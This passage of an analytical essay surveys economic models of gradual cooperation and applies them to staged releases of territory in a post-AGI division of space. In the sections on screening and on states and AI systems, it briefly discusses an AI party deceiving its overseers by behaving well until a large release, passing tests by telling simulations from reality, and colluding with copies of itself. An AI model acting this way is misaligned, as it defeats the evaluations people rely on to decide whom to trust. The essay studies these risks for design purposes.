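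Lockwood and Thomas prove that the parties stop short of full cooperation whenever payoffs are smooth, meaning that they have no jumps or kinks near full cooperation. Near that point, another joint step brings almost no net gain, but a party that skips its own part still avoids the whole loss that part would bring it. More patient parties get closer to full cooperation but never reach it.

But the gap matters less as δ approaches 1, because the parties' average payoffs approach what they would get from immediate full cooperation. In the launcher example, the average payoff is exactly δ times that ideal, so the parties get 80% of it when δ is 0.8 and 99% when δ is 0.99. Patient parties keep only a few launchers, and giving those up would hardly benefit them on balance.

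Payoffs that are not smooth can give very different results. Suppose a party loses 0.6 units for every launcher it gives up, including the last, and the other party gains 1 unit. Lockwood and Thomas's formula then implies that disarmament approaches completion if δ is above 0.6 and never starts if δ is below 0.6. If steps are a century apart and both parties discount at 0.1% a year, δ is about 0.90, and they would dismantle a third of their launchers in the first step and a total of 56% by the end of the second. At 1% a year, δ is only 0.37, and they would dismantle none.

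The worst case for a designer is a benefit that arrives only at the end. In one such example, Lockwood and Thomas find that even extremely patient parties never collect the final benefit and average about 0.5 units per period, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation. Giving up launchers might work like this, because a party with one launcher left could still send a self-copying probe into the remainder. If so, mutual disarmament alone would never make the remainder safe.

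### Leaving some room to reverse

Making concessions less permanent can help. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, an earlier version of the same paper, Lockwood and Thomas (1999) let each party reverse a small percentage of its cooperation. This makes cheating more tempting, because the cheat can take something back as well as refuse to give more, but it also lets the victim respond more harshly. They show that the harsher response outweighs the extra temptation if the reversible share is small, and that with linear payoffs this is true for a share of any size. If the parties are patient enough, any reversibility lets them move to full cooperation immediately.

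Putting launchers into storage instead of destroying them would be risky, because a party that reactivated one could settle territory that nobody could retake. A cheat in this model, by contrast, gains only a somewhat better payoff until the other side responds. Reversibility suits inspection better, because if one party expelled the inspectors, the others could do the same, and nobody would have gained any stars in the meantime.

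### When a concession strengthens the other side

A concession may also improve the other party's outside option, which is what it would get by abandoning the talks. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, show that this is enough to make concessions gradual, provided abandoning the talks wastes something compared with a negotiated deal.

An earlier model in *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations* (Compte and Jehiel, 1995) quantifies how small the concessions must be. Two parties take turns either conceding part of whatever is still in dispute or calling an arbitrator, who splits the rest equally at a cost of c to each side. Neither party can take back a concession.

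Suppose an amount X is still in dispute and A is thinking of conceding C. By calling the arbitrator now, A would get X/2 − c. If A concedes first and B then calls the arbitrator, B gets C + (X − C)/2 − c. Neither party will accept less than it could get this way, and together they cannot get more than X. Adding the two amounts gives

X + C/2 − 2c ≤ X,

so C can be at most 4c. Anything larger would make B's outside option so good that A would have done better to call the arbitrator.

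The same reasoning applies to a division of space if the alternative to a deal is a fight that leaves earlier concessions in place and, on average, splits the rest evenly. If the damage from fighting would equal 10% of the remainder for each side, neither should ever concede more than 40% of it at once. If better weapons cut the damage to 0.5%, the limit falls to 2%, and settling everything would take at least 50 concessions.

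Waiting through that many rounds may be worse for both parties than fighting. In Compte and Jehiel's model, the parties enjoy nothing until the negotiation ends. If each round of waiting reduced the prize's value by 0.1%, 50 rounds would reduce it by nearly 5%. If fighting would destroy only 1% in total, both parties would prefer to fight immediately. Releasing part of the prize after each concession would reduce the loss from waiting, because the parties could use that part in the meantime.

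The model is also discouraging because, at some points, each party would rather wait for the other to concede first, so the talks stall until the arbitrator intervenes. A custodian could intervene in a similar way by setting a date for each step and requiring both parties to act on that date.

### Contributing to a joint project

Some concessions go toward something that everyone uses, such as guards the parties might jointly send into the remainder. Economists model these as contribution games, in which parties add to a common project over time and cannot withdraw what they put in.

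In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) model two parties who take turns contributing to a project that pays off only when it is finished. According to Lockwood and Thomas's summary, nobody contributes anything if neither party would be willing to complete the project alone, even when completing it would benefit them jointly. Part of the gradualism in this model arises because large contributions cost disproportionately more than small ones, so the parties would want to spread them out even if they trusted each other.

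Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, let the parties contribute at the same time, and found that this can keep the project from failing. In the version of their model that Lockwood and Thomas analyse, two parties benefit from the first contribution onward. Suppose each unit costs its contributor 1 and is worth 0.6 to each party, so that its value exceeds its cost for the two together but not for the contributor alone. If the discount factor δ is above two-thirds, contributions can continue indefinitely and bring the project ever closer to completion. At a δ of 0.9, each contribution is about 74% as large as the one before. Lockwood and Thomas prove that the parties cannot do better than this, and that they contribute nothing if δ is two-thirds or less.

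Cooperation would unravel in this version too if the final date were fixed. Marx and Matthews also consider projects that bring an extra benefit when completed, which gives the parties a reason to make the last contribution. A custodian could create such a benefit by withholding part of the universe until all the guards were in place.

Parties can sometimes finish in two large steps instead of many small ones, however. *Smooth Monotone Contribution Games* (Matthews 2006) describes a 2003 result by Compte and Jehiel in which two parties take turns contributing to a project that yields benefits only when complete. Suppose a guard force costs 100 units and is worth 80 to A and 60 to B. If the parties are patient enough, B contributes 20 and A then contributes the other 80 all at once. A contributes as much as the guards are worth to it, so B gets the entire net gain of 40. A designer who wanted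 a more even split would have to set the size of the tranches to produce it.

### How much time gradual steps take

Compte and Jehiel treat gradual concessions as a cause of wasteful delay, since a deal takes at least 1/(4c) rounds. Matthews replies, in effect, that many rounds need not take long, because each can be short. His 2006 paper considers several parties with smooth payoffs, none of whom would ever want to contribute more on its own. It proves that as the time between moves shrinks towards zero, the parties can get as close as they like to an efficient outcome in what he calls the "twinkling of the eye".

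Any sequence of contributions that works when the parties are sufficiently patient from one move to the next gets close to its limit after some fixed number of moves. If each move takes half as long, the parties get there in half the time. Shorter moves also mean less discounting between them, so the sequence still works. The many moves the parties need therefore don't have to take many years.

Lockwood and Thomas observe the same about their own model, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis. Both sides accept that when payoffs are smooth and the parties discount the future, no sequence of permanent steps reaches full cooperation exactly. In *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games* (2011), Matthews extends this finding from two identical parties to any number of different ones.

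The important practical factor is how quickly each party can see the other's last step and respond. In the launcher example, the parties take 16 moves to get nine-tenths of the way to their limit, however patient they are. The table assumes they discount the future at 1% a year.

| Time between moves | Share of launchers the parties approach dismantling | Time taken by 16 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.9% | 16 months |
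| 1 year | 99% | 16 years |
| 10 years | 91% | 160 years |
| 100 years | 37% | 1,600 years |

Near the Sun, the time between moves depends on how fast the parties can dismantle a launcher and confirm that it is gone. Between settled star systems, it is at least the time light takes to travel from one to the other. Two parties 100 light-years apart could not get beyond the last row even if they saw every step perfectly. A designer therefore has good reason to complete any exchange of permanent concessions before the settlers leave.

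Speeding up the moves helps even impatient parties, who still discount each year as heavily as before. Lowering the discount rate has a different effect. Matthews points out that in a contribution game, where a party contributes once and the benefits last forever, a discount rate near zero would make the benefits far outweigh any contribution. The parties would then have no difficulty cooperating to begin with.

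With three or more parties, fast moves cannot produce every efficient outcome. In one of Matthews's examples, each of three parties gets a benefit of 2√X from a total contribution of X. The three together do best at a total of 9, but two parties contributing by themselves would choose 4.

Suppose two of the parties contributed 4.5 each and the third contributed nothing. Each contributor would gain 6 − 4.5, or 1.5, more than the 1 unit it could gain alone. But if each has contributed 2 when the total reaches 4, each is already gaining 2 and would do better to stop there. Matthews proves that at least one contributor will refuse to continue, however the parties arrange the steps. The total can approach the efficient level only if each party contributes at least 1 and no more than 5. A great power that expected everyone else to give up their launchers while it kept its own could therefore prevent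 the exchange from getting close to completion.

### Phased trade agreements

Trade agreements show that parties may move in gradual steps even when the steps are easy to reverse. Governments have usually cut tariffs gradually, although any of them could raise its tariffs again. Lockwood and Thomas attribute this to changes in the economy. Governments may be too tempted to violate complete free trade at first, but a partial opening moves workers and skills into export industries, which makes a later violation less attractive or more costly.

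In *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements* (Chisik 1998), firms invest in factories that are useful only for trade with a particular partner. They cannot recover that money if the agreement collapses, so each round of investment raises the penalty for breaking it and makes a deeper agreement possible. Between releases, the parties to a division of space could imitate this by building industries that depend on one another. Permanent concessions would then make the penalty grow over time, whereas in Lockwood and Thomas's model each step leaves less to withhold.

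World Trade Organization rules allow a country to answer a violation only by withdrawing equivalent concessions. *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments* (Lockwood and Zissimos, 2002) shows that governments can never reach free trade under such a limit, and that tariff cuts have to be gradual if the rules also limit how far a government can deviate. The terms of a division could impose a similar limit, for example by reducing a violator's next tranche by exactly what it had gained. This would give up most of the leverage that the withheld share provides, though it might seem fair.

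### A four-step exchange

Suppose two parties are each due 40 units of the remainder in four tranches. At each step, both make a concession at the same time, inspectors confirm the concessions, and the custodian releases a tranche to each party that complied. If a party refuses, it gets no more tranches and the exchange ends.

The parties admit inspectors, dismantle half their launchers, renounce all claims beyond the agreed share, and then dismantle the remaining launchers. A has more launchers than B, so it gives up more by dismantling them, while B has made larger claims.

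The inspectors can see everything, so q is 1 and the compliance condition becomes G ≤ V − W. G is the loss a party avoids by refusing the current step. V is the value of the tranches still to come, including the one for this step, minus what the party will lose through its later concessions. W is what the party could seize from the remainder with the launchers it still has. Neither party discounts the future. The figures are invented.

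| Step | Party | G | W | V − W with four equal tranches | V − W with tranches of 4, 10, 6 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Admit inspectors | A | 3 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| | B | 3 | 2 | 23 | 23 |
| 2. Dismantle half the launchers | A | 8 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| | B | 4 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| 3. Renounce claims | A | 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| | B | 7 | 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 4. Dismantle the other launchers | A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
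| | B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

With equal tranches, B would comply at every step, but A would refuse at the second, where it would save 8 units and forfeit only 6. If A complied there, it would refuse at the fourth. The second schedule gives each party the same total but holds back half of it for the final step, and both parties comply throughout.

A's outside option changes as Compte and Jehiel's work would suggest. It rises from 12 to 14 at the second step, because B would dismantle half its launchers while A kept all of its own, leaving B less able to pursue a raid. It falls to 6 once A has also dismantled half, then rises to 8 at the last step, when B would have no launchers left.

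The parties could reduce this last temptation by having A go first. B would still have half its launchers while A decided, so A could seize only 6 units, and the final tranche would need to be at least 14 units instead of 16. B's temptation would stay the same, because if B refused, it would face a disarmed A in either case. Lockwood and Thomas find that taking turns never improves on moving together, but their model doesn't include raids.

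The table leaves out what each party gains from the other's disarmament. Counting it would strengthen the incentives at the first three steps, when the other party still has concessions to make, but not at the fourth. Without tranches, both parties would therefore refuse the last step and, expecting this, refuse the earlier ones too. The custodian's final tranche makes a last step possible, so the parties can dismantle every launcher. This works only if the custodian releases the tranche after the inspectors have confirmed the dismantling. If each tranche came before the concession it was meant to secure, both parties would take the last one and keep their launchers.

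Even then, the custodian has secured only the destruction of existing launchers. Either party could start building new ones the day after the final release. The inspectors would have to stay, and the parties would need some other way to stop anyone from expelling them.

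## Starting small to learn whom to trust

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows how patient each party is and how much it could gain from a breach. A real designer would have to guess, and the parties would have good reason to mislead the designer. A small first tranche can reduce the guesswork, because a party that means to cheat may do so at once, while the others have little at risk. Economists call this screening, which means offering everyone the same terms and learning about each party from its response.

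Suppose the custodian releases tranches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units to a new party, ten years apart. After any release, the party can seize from a neighbour as much as it has just received, but the others always notice and give it nothing more. A faithful party never does this, perhaps because its own laws or values forbid it, while a self-interested party does it when it would gain the most. The table shows what each plan is worth to a self-interested party on the day of the first release, excluding the first tranche, which the party keeps in any case.

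| Party cheats after | Value if it discounts at 20% a year | Value if it discounts at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st tranche | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2nd tranche | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| 3rd tranche | 0.53 | 8.4 |
| 4th tranche | 0.49 | 17.0 |
| 5th tranche | 0.48 | 32.5 |

The impatient party seizes 1 unit immediately and forfeits the other 30. The patient one behaves perfectly for forty years and then seizes 16.

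### Watson's models of cautious partners

The economist Joel Watson studied how far starting small can help when neither side knows the other's intentions. His *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who jointly set the stakes of their relationship and separately decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. A good partner is one with whom cooperation could last if both sides knew each other's incentives. A bad partner will betray sooner or later. His *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) shows that two good partners can build lasting cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first, because they can begin with very low stakes and raise them over time.

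*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) gives exact formulas for a version in which only one side is uncertain. A principal sets the stakes, and an agent either cooperates, which benefits both, or betrays, which ends the relationship. Let x be what the agent would gain by betraying and c what the principal would lose, both measured in years of cooperation at the current stakes. With a discount rate of r, cooperating forever at constant stakes is worth 1/r years, or ten years at a rate of 10% a year. An agent is good if x is below 1/r and bad if it is above.

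Suppose the principal thinks there is only a 1% chance that the agent is good, and that the principal would lose one year's benefits if betrayed. Trusting the agent fully from the start would bring a 1% chance of ten years' benefits, worth 0.1 years on average, and a 99% chance of losing a year's benefits, so the principal would refuse.

Low stakes shrink the possible loss, but the principal can't then raise them too fast, or bad agents will wait for a bigger prize. An agent that waits a little longer enjoys more cooperation and sees the prize grow, but receives the prize later. These effects balance when the stakes grow at a rate of

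r − 1/x.

If r is 10%, an agent with an x of 30 years is indifferent between betraying now and waiting when the stakes grow by 6.7% a year. An agent with an x of 12 years will wait unless growth is below 1.7%. The most tempted agents therefore betray first, and the stakes have to rise more and more slowly as the remaining bad agents become harder to tell from good ones.

### When the parties can change the schedule

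The principal might like to expose every bad agent at the beginning by starting with very low stakes and raising them so slowly that no bad agent gains by waiting to misbehave. But once an agent has passed this test, the principal knows it is good, and both would gain by abandoning the slow schedule and going straight to full stakes. A bad agent that foresees this will behave well at first, so the test no longer works.

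The same thing can happen with the five tranches. Suppose the custodian knows that a party is either faithful or the impatient kind in the table. After the party honours the first tranche, the custodian has no reason to hold back the other 30 units. A party that expects to receive them all at the second release can plan to seize 30 more then. At a discount rate of 20% a year, this plan is worth 9.7 units on the first day, compared with 1 for cheating immediately, so the impatient party would wait too.

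A principal can also be tempted to slow down. If all the bad agents are waiting for the stakes to peak, the principal will want to stop just short of the peak and repeat the previous step. Hua and Watson look for schedules that the principal would never want to speed up or slow down in this way. Several exist when the agent acts at fixed intervals, but they converge on a single path as the intervals shrink. Bad agents drop out gradually along this path, and for every 1% by which their betrayals shrink the pool of possible agents, the stakes rise by about (1 + rc)%. If a fraction q of agents is good, the stakes must therefore start at

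q^(1 + rc)

of their eventual level. In the example with a 1% chance of a good agent, they start at about 0.6%. If a betrayal cost ten years' benefits instead of one, they would start at 0.01%. The starting level is never zero, so some cooperation is always possible, but the principal's expected benefit shrinks in the same proportion. By Hua and Watson's formula for one set of temptations, with a discount rate of 10% a year, full trust takes about 83 years if a third of agents are good and 149 years if only a fifth are.

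Watson's two earlier papers differ in the same way. The 2002 paper describes the most efficient arrangements, in which the types separate quickly. In the 1999 paper, the arrangement must survive renegotiation, and the types separate more slowly. A custodian that wants a quick test must therefore be able to commit to a slow timetable that holds even after everyone can see that the party has passed. The designer could build the timetable into the guards, but then could not correct it later.

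Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, consider a related difficulty, in which people can cheat one partner and then find another who knows nothing of their past. If every new relationship starts small, a cheat gains little at first from a new partner, which discourages cheating. But each pair would rather skip the slow start and rely on everyone else to keep to it. Ghosh and Ray show that this conflict disappears if the population contains enough short-sighted cheats, since each pair then wants to begin cautiously for its own protection. In a division of space, an expelled company might return under a new name, or an AI system as a copy. Giving all newcomers small first tranches would make that less attractive.

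### The patient deceiver

In the five-tranche example, suppose the other parties initially think there is a 50% chance that the newcomer is faithful, a 25% chance that it is an impatient deceiver and a 25% chance that it is a patient one. If it honours the first tranche, they can rule out the impatient kind, and the chance that it is faithful rises to 67%. A faithful party and a patient deceiver would both go on to honour the second, third and fourth tranches, so if the newcomer does this, the chance stays at 67% from the tenth year to the fortieth.

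This happens whenever each tranche is larger than the last by the same factor, g, and a cheat can seize the equivalent of its latest tranche. Let δ be the value now of one unit due at the next release. Cheating now gains the party the equivalent of its latest tranche. Waiting until the next release gains it the next tranche and a seizure of equal size, together worth 2gδ times as much. If 2gδ is below 1, the party cheats after the first release. If it is above 1, waiting is always better while another release is due, so the party cheats only after the last one.

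Small first tranches work worst against the parties that are best able to wait for large ones. If each tranche is double the last and they are released ten years apart, the first exposes only parties that discount at more than about 15% a year. With a century between releases, the threshold falls to 1.4%. The elected government in the earlier table of incentives, with a discount rate of 5%, would then reveal itself, but the person who does not age and the AI system would both wait. Even a thousand years between releases would not expose the AI system.

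A designer can expose more patient parties by making the tranches grow more slowly as the schedule goes on, much as the stakes do in Hua and Watson's model. The next table shows one such schedule, again with ten years between releases.

| Tranche | Size | Next tranche compared with this one | Self-interested parties that cheat at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | Twice as large | Those that discount at more than 14.9% a year |
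| 2nd | 2.0 | A fifth larger | Those between 9.1% and 14.9% |
| 3rd | 2.4 | The same | Those between 7.2% and 9.1% |
| 4th | 2.4 | Half as large | Those below 7.2% |
| 5th | 1.2 | – | None left |

Every self-interested party that discounts the future at all now reveals itself before the last tranche. None of them can seize more than 2.4 units, about a quarter of the total. With doubling tranches, a patient deceiver could seize 16 of 31 units.

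But this schedule exposes self-interested parties by giving them a reason to cheat. Growing tranches give them a reason to comply, and can keep them honest until the last release. A designer has little need to know who is faithful if the parties' holdings will be secure after that release, and should then prefer growing tranches. If a later breach would be disastrous, provoking smaller breaches beforehand may be worthwhile to find out who would commit it.

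The designer also has to decide how much a wrong guess matters. A party that passes all these tests is faithful only in the sense that it has refused every prize offered so far. The second schedule doesn't show how it would respond to a chance to seize 1,000 units.

### Experiments with gradual trust

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, compared starting small with an all-or-nothing choice to test whether it helps. They recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz and made each a sender or a receiver. In the gradual version of the game, the sender chose no, low, medium or high trust, and the receiver either returned the trust or kept the proceeds. In the binary version, the sender could choose only no trust or high trust. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another, and each student played with a series of partners.

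One in eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust. The researchers also varied the senders' payoffs, and in the harshest condition three of the eight receivers were computers that always cheated. The table shows how much of the joint gain from full cooperation the players achieved once they had some experience.

| Condition | Gradual trust | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33% | 46% |
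| Larger losses when a receiver cheats | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gains from cooperation | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gains and three cheating computers | 13% | 1% |

Only the first and last differences were statistically significant. Starting small preserved some cooperation when cheats were common and the rewards of trust were modest. In the baseline, however, most senders trusted immediately when they had to trust fully or not at all, and enough receivers repaid them that starting small mainly delayed the gains.

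This fits the researchers' theory. In the baseline, a sender who can't start small should choose high trust if the chance that the receiver is reliably honest exceeds about 16%. With smaller gains, the threshold rises to 33%. In a division of space, the threshold could be far higher because a party could lose territory permanently, which would strengthen the case for a small first tranche.

Some receivers in the experiment also deceived senders. In the first round of the baseline gradual game, human receivers reciprocated 59% of the time when trust was low, 29% when it was medium and 24% when it was high. In a questionnaire afterwards, many receivers said they had imitated the honest computer at low stakes, hoping the sender would trust them with more. A sender who took the return of a small sum as evidence that the receiver would return a large one would often have been wrong.

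Receivers also tended to return high trust more often in the binary game than in the gradual one. Kartal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, either of which would be a hidden drawback of starting small. Frequent testing may signal distrust and make people less willing to cooperate, or the gradual game may help them see how profitable cheating is.

In the two-round prisoner's dilemma that Andreoni and Samuelson studied, the experimenters decided how to split the stakes between the rounds. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, let 66 new subjects at the University of Wisconsin choose the split. Before each game, both players proposed a split, and a computer picked one at random. In the sessions of 20 games, the share of players who on average put more than half the stakes in the second round rose from 36% in the first six games to 54%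 in the last six. In a longer session of 40 games, the share rose from 45% to 64%.

Joint earnings were highest with about two-thirds of the stakes in the second round, almost the same share as when a computer had chosen the split. The researchers give two reasons why enlarging the second round eventually lowers joint earnings, and both also apply to tranches. As the second round grows, even players who intend to defect have more reason to cooperate in the first, so cooperation there becomes a weaker sign of good intentions. Defecting in the second round also becomes more tempting.

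Players also did better when they had chosen the stakes themselves. In the second half of the 20-game sessions, they earned about 19% more from fairly even splits than players did from the same splits set by a computer, perhaps because proposing a balanced split signals a willingness to cooperate. Players cooperated more in the first round when they could infer that their partner had also proposed one. But the players who proposed such splits may have been more cooperative to begin with. A custodian could ask the parties to propose their own schedules, but a deceiver who knew what the proposals were for would submit a balanced one.

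Other results are less clear. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) found evidence that people contribute more to a common fund when they can commit in small steps. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson, 2008) compared several versions of an investment game. In one, the first player's investments in the other could only increase. In others, they could only decrease, could go either way, or happened just once. The researchers describe the results as mixed. Repeated play broadly led to more cooperation than a single decision, and people seemed to prefer building trust gradually when they had the choice, but that preference does not show that gradual steps work better than other kinds of repeated play.

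Hua and Watson also cite a coordination experiment in which 256 people in Beijing, mostly students, played in groups of four. In each period, every member contributed either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone didn't, those who had contributed lost their stakes. From the seventh period to the twelfth, every group faced the same high stake of 14 points, or 12 in a few sessions, but the groups reached it in different ways.

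| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups in which all four contributed in the twelfth period |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 17% |
| 2 points throughout, then a jump | 33% |
| Rising from 2 points to 12 in equal steps | 61% |

The jump was damaging even though about 70% of those groups had coordinated at 2 points. The share of people contributing fell by only about 15 percentage points, but one person holding out was enough to ruin the outcome for a group. When the researchers reshuffled everyone into new groups, people who had gone through the gradual increase were at first more likely to contribute than the rest (86% versus 74%). The difference disappeared after one period, once they had seen how their new partners behaved.

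Nobody in this game could profit by holding out if the other three contributed. The game therefore shows that gradual steps can build confidence among parties that all want the arrangement to succeed, but it provides no evidence that those steps expose a cheat. Confidence still matters in a division of space, because a party that expects the others to strike may strike first.

### From students to states and AI systems

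The participants in these experiments had little at stake. They earned about $3 each in Beijing and about €33 each in Vienna and Konstanz. A student who is honest when a few euros are at stake might not be when the stake is a galaxy. Cheating in the laboratory also couldn't make a participant strong enough to overturn the rules, but seizing territory might make a party that strong.

The experiments probably also exaggerate how much early conduct reveals. Kartal and colleagues deliberately made the receivers impatient by making a payoff in the next round worth only half as much as the same payoff now. At that rate, a self-interested receiver did best to cheat as soon as trust reached the medium level. A party that discounted the future by 1% a year could find it worthwhile to wait through many more tests before cheating.

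The models assume that a party's type never changes, which may not hold for states. A government that honours a small tranche may have been out of office for decades when a large one arrives. The small tranche is then a better test of the state's institutions, such as whether courts or rival parties can hold a new leader to an old promise, than of that leader's intentions.

An AI system's disposition could be more stable, and its developers could test copies of it in thousands of simulated releases, including some with very large prizes. That would avoid the main weakness of small tranches, but only if the system could not tell a simulation from a real release, since a deceiver that could would pass every simulation. Copies that shared the same aims might also accept small losses so that another copy could receive the large tranche, so their good conduct would be poor evidence even if the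 stakes were real to each of them.

A designer could still use small first tranches to remove impatient parties and let well-meaning ones gain confidence in each other. But before each larger release, the designer should recheck the compliance condition as if the party were purely self-interested, however long its record of good conduct.

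## Writing terms for tranches whose details are unknown

A designer can recheck a party's incentives before each release only if everyone knows what the party must comply with. Nobody can now say what will count as good conduct in a thousand years, because nobody knows which technologies will be dangerous by then or what kinds of minds will need protection. The agreement will therefore be an incomplete contract, one that leaves out some of what matters to the parties or depends on facts they could not prove to a judge.

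The drafters could include a procedure for revising the terms as events unfold. But *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) finds that such procedures can fill the gaps only within severe limits, because the parties can always scrap the original contract and negotiate a new one.

### Contracts that rule outcomes out

Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties commit never to consider anything off the list, and later bargain freely over what is on it. For example, an impresario and a pianist might agree on the fee a year before a concert and choose the music closer to the date. A longer list makes it easier to adapt to circumstances but also leaves more to bargain over, which can hurt a party that has already spent money on the deal.

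In their example, a buyer needs an input worth 20 units. Supplying it will cost the seller either 10 or 16, with equal probability. Both parties will learn the cost, but neither could prove it in court. The buyer must also first make an investment that is useless without the input. The table compares a contract that fixes the price with one that leaves it open, and its figures do not subtract the cost of the investment.

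| | Price fixed at 10 | Price open between 10 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost is 10 | They trade at 10 | They trade at 15 |
| Seller's cost is 16 | No trade | They trade at 16 |
| Average joint gain | 5 | 7 |
| Buyer's average gain | 5 | 4.5 |

The open price lets every worthwhile trade go ahead, but a buyer who had to invest 4.75 units would lose money under it and so would not invest. The fixed price protects the buyer but prevents half the trades. The parties can also fix the price for half of the period and leave it open for the rest, which gives this buyer exactly 4.75 units.

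Parties that divide space in stages can similarly write precise terms for the first tranche, which has to compensate them for the concessions they make now, and looser terms for later tranches.

Hart and Moore also explain that it is more important to settle the price in advance than the quality, because the buyer and seller have directly opposed interests in the price, while their interests in quality partly coincide. In a division of space, the shares correspond to the price. If a party dismantled its launchers in return for a later tranche of unspecified size, the others could bargain the size down once the launchers were gone. Rules for handling a new technology are more like quality, since everyone may want them to work well. Even there, Hart and Moore recommend leaving open only what is uncertain.

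Their model assumes that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Guards that no majority could reprogram might make that commitment possible in a division of space. If the parties can overrule the guards, Moore and Hart's earlier warning applies.

### Whether anything serves as collateral

Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, considers a profitable venture whose entrepreneur needs outside money. Once the money is spent, the entrepreneur can hold up the investor by demanding a larger share of the proceeds. The textbook chapter *Some Determinants of Borrowing Capacity* notes that this threat is most serious when the venture cannot be completed without the entrepreneur and the entrepreneur has attractive opportunities elsewhere. Neher's remedy is to invest in rounds, so that the early rounds create collateral for the later ones.

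As a simplified example, suppose a venture costs 55 units and returns 100. If the investor pays everything at once and the entrepreneur then threatens to quit, the investor would recover nothing without the entrepreneur, so they split the 100 equally. The investor would get only 50 and therefore refuses to invest. Now suppose the investor first pays 15, waits for the entrepreneur to turn it into equipment the investor could sell for 15, and then pays the other 40. If the entrepreneur then threatens to quit, the investor gets 15 plus half of the remaining 85, or 57.5 in all, so the venture is worth financing.

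Pitchford and Snyder point out that the investor's bargaining position improves over time in Neher's model, so the instalments eventually grow and come to an end, unlike those in their own model.

In a division of space, the closest equivalent of the entrepreneur's equipment is territory that the custodian has already released. But the recipient controls that territory, and if defence has the advantage over attack, the others probably can't take it back.

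The parties would have to create collateral deliberately. Each could keep some of its property where the others could confiscate it, such as factories near the Sun under joint guard. It could go on using the factories while it complied, so the deposit might cost it little. If the deposit is worth D, the compliance condition becomes

G ≤ q(V − W + D).

In the earlier example with ten equal tranches, a violator could seize a fifth of the other party's holdings, and the agreement broke down after the sixth release. If each party kept a fifth of its own holdings on deposit, a violator would lose as much as it gained, even after the last release. If the others responded to only half of all breaches, each party would have to deposit two-fifths of its holdings.

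Deposits become harder to arrange as the parties spread out, because the deposited property has to stay within the other parties' reach. Whoever guards it may also be tempted to falsely claim a breach. Smirnov and Wait (2007), in *Staged Financing with a Variable Return*, place no restrictions on how collateral grows and still find that some profitable projects fail to go ahead, even if the entrepreneur has money or nobody discounts the future.

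### What to fix and what to leave open

The drafters should fix the shares first. They can do so without a map, for example by giving a party a tenth of every tranche. Leaving the shares open would favour whoever expected to be strongest when the talks resumed.

They might also guarantee each party a minimum that it receives whatever it does. This weakens the deterrent by raising W, but it may also reassure a party that fears unfair exclusion. Suppose a party's future tranches are worth 100 units, it could seize nothing from the remainder, and the others detect and answer half of all breaches. If it thinks the promise has a 60% chance of being kept, it will resist a breach worth up to 0.5 × 60, or 30 units. Guaranteeing it 10 units raises W to 10. If that also raises its confidence to 80%, the limit rises to 0.5 × (80 − 10), or 35 units. In this example, the guarantee strengthens the deterrent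 as long as it raises confidence by more than 10 percentage points.

A guaranteed minimum protects people only if they still have it when they need it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes forbidding people to sell their shares of space, pledge them as collateral or lease them out for a thousand years. It cites post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, so that within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

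The parties also have to settle the release procedure at the start, including who votes, how large a majority release requires, and when the voters must decide. Otherwise the parties would have to agree on a procedure during their first serious dispute.

The drafters could prohibit the clear cases now and leave the exact boundaries of the conduct rules to a later body. Hart and Moore would also write the contract this way, ruling out what the parties already know to be unacceptable. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario bans torture and slavery, acknowledges that an advanced superintelligence may need considerable reflection to work out precisely what such bans cover.

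*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members reauthorise them. That would suit the conduct rules and the body that interprets them, but letting the shares or the guards expire would be dangerous, because a failed vote could start a race for the whole remainder.

### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat's founders fixed some terms in 1964 and left others for later. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had a large technological lead and wanted to move quickly. It got 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. In return, it promised to hold talks later on definitive agreements. Everyone expected its lead to shrink by then, so the European governments could hope for better terms.

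The interim agreements also restricted what those talks could decide. The definitive agreements had to protect investments already made, give every party a say in policy, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union, and keep to the principle of a single global system. The interim agreements left open who would manage the system and how many votes the United States would have.

The founders used a falling threshold to break deadlocks. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the support of the United States and of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the 12.5% fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently, and the United States still needed allies.

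The satellites kept working during the talks. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis for the new agreements, which capped the US share of the votes at 40% and ended management of the system by COMSAT, an American company.

The principle of a single system fared worse, because the definitive agreements repeated it but also created a procedure for setting up separate systems. Although the principle had been fixed in advance, the members weakened it once enough of them wanted to.

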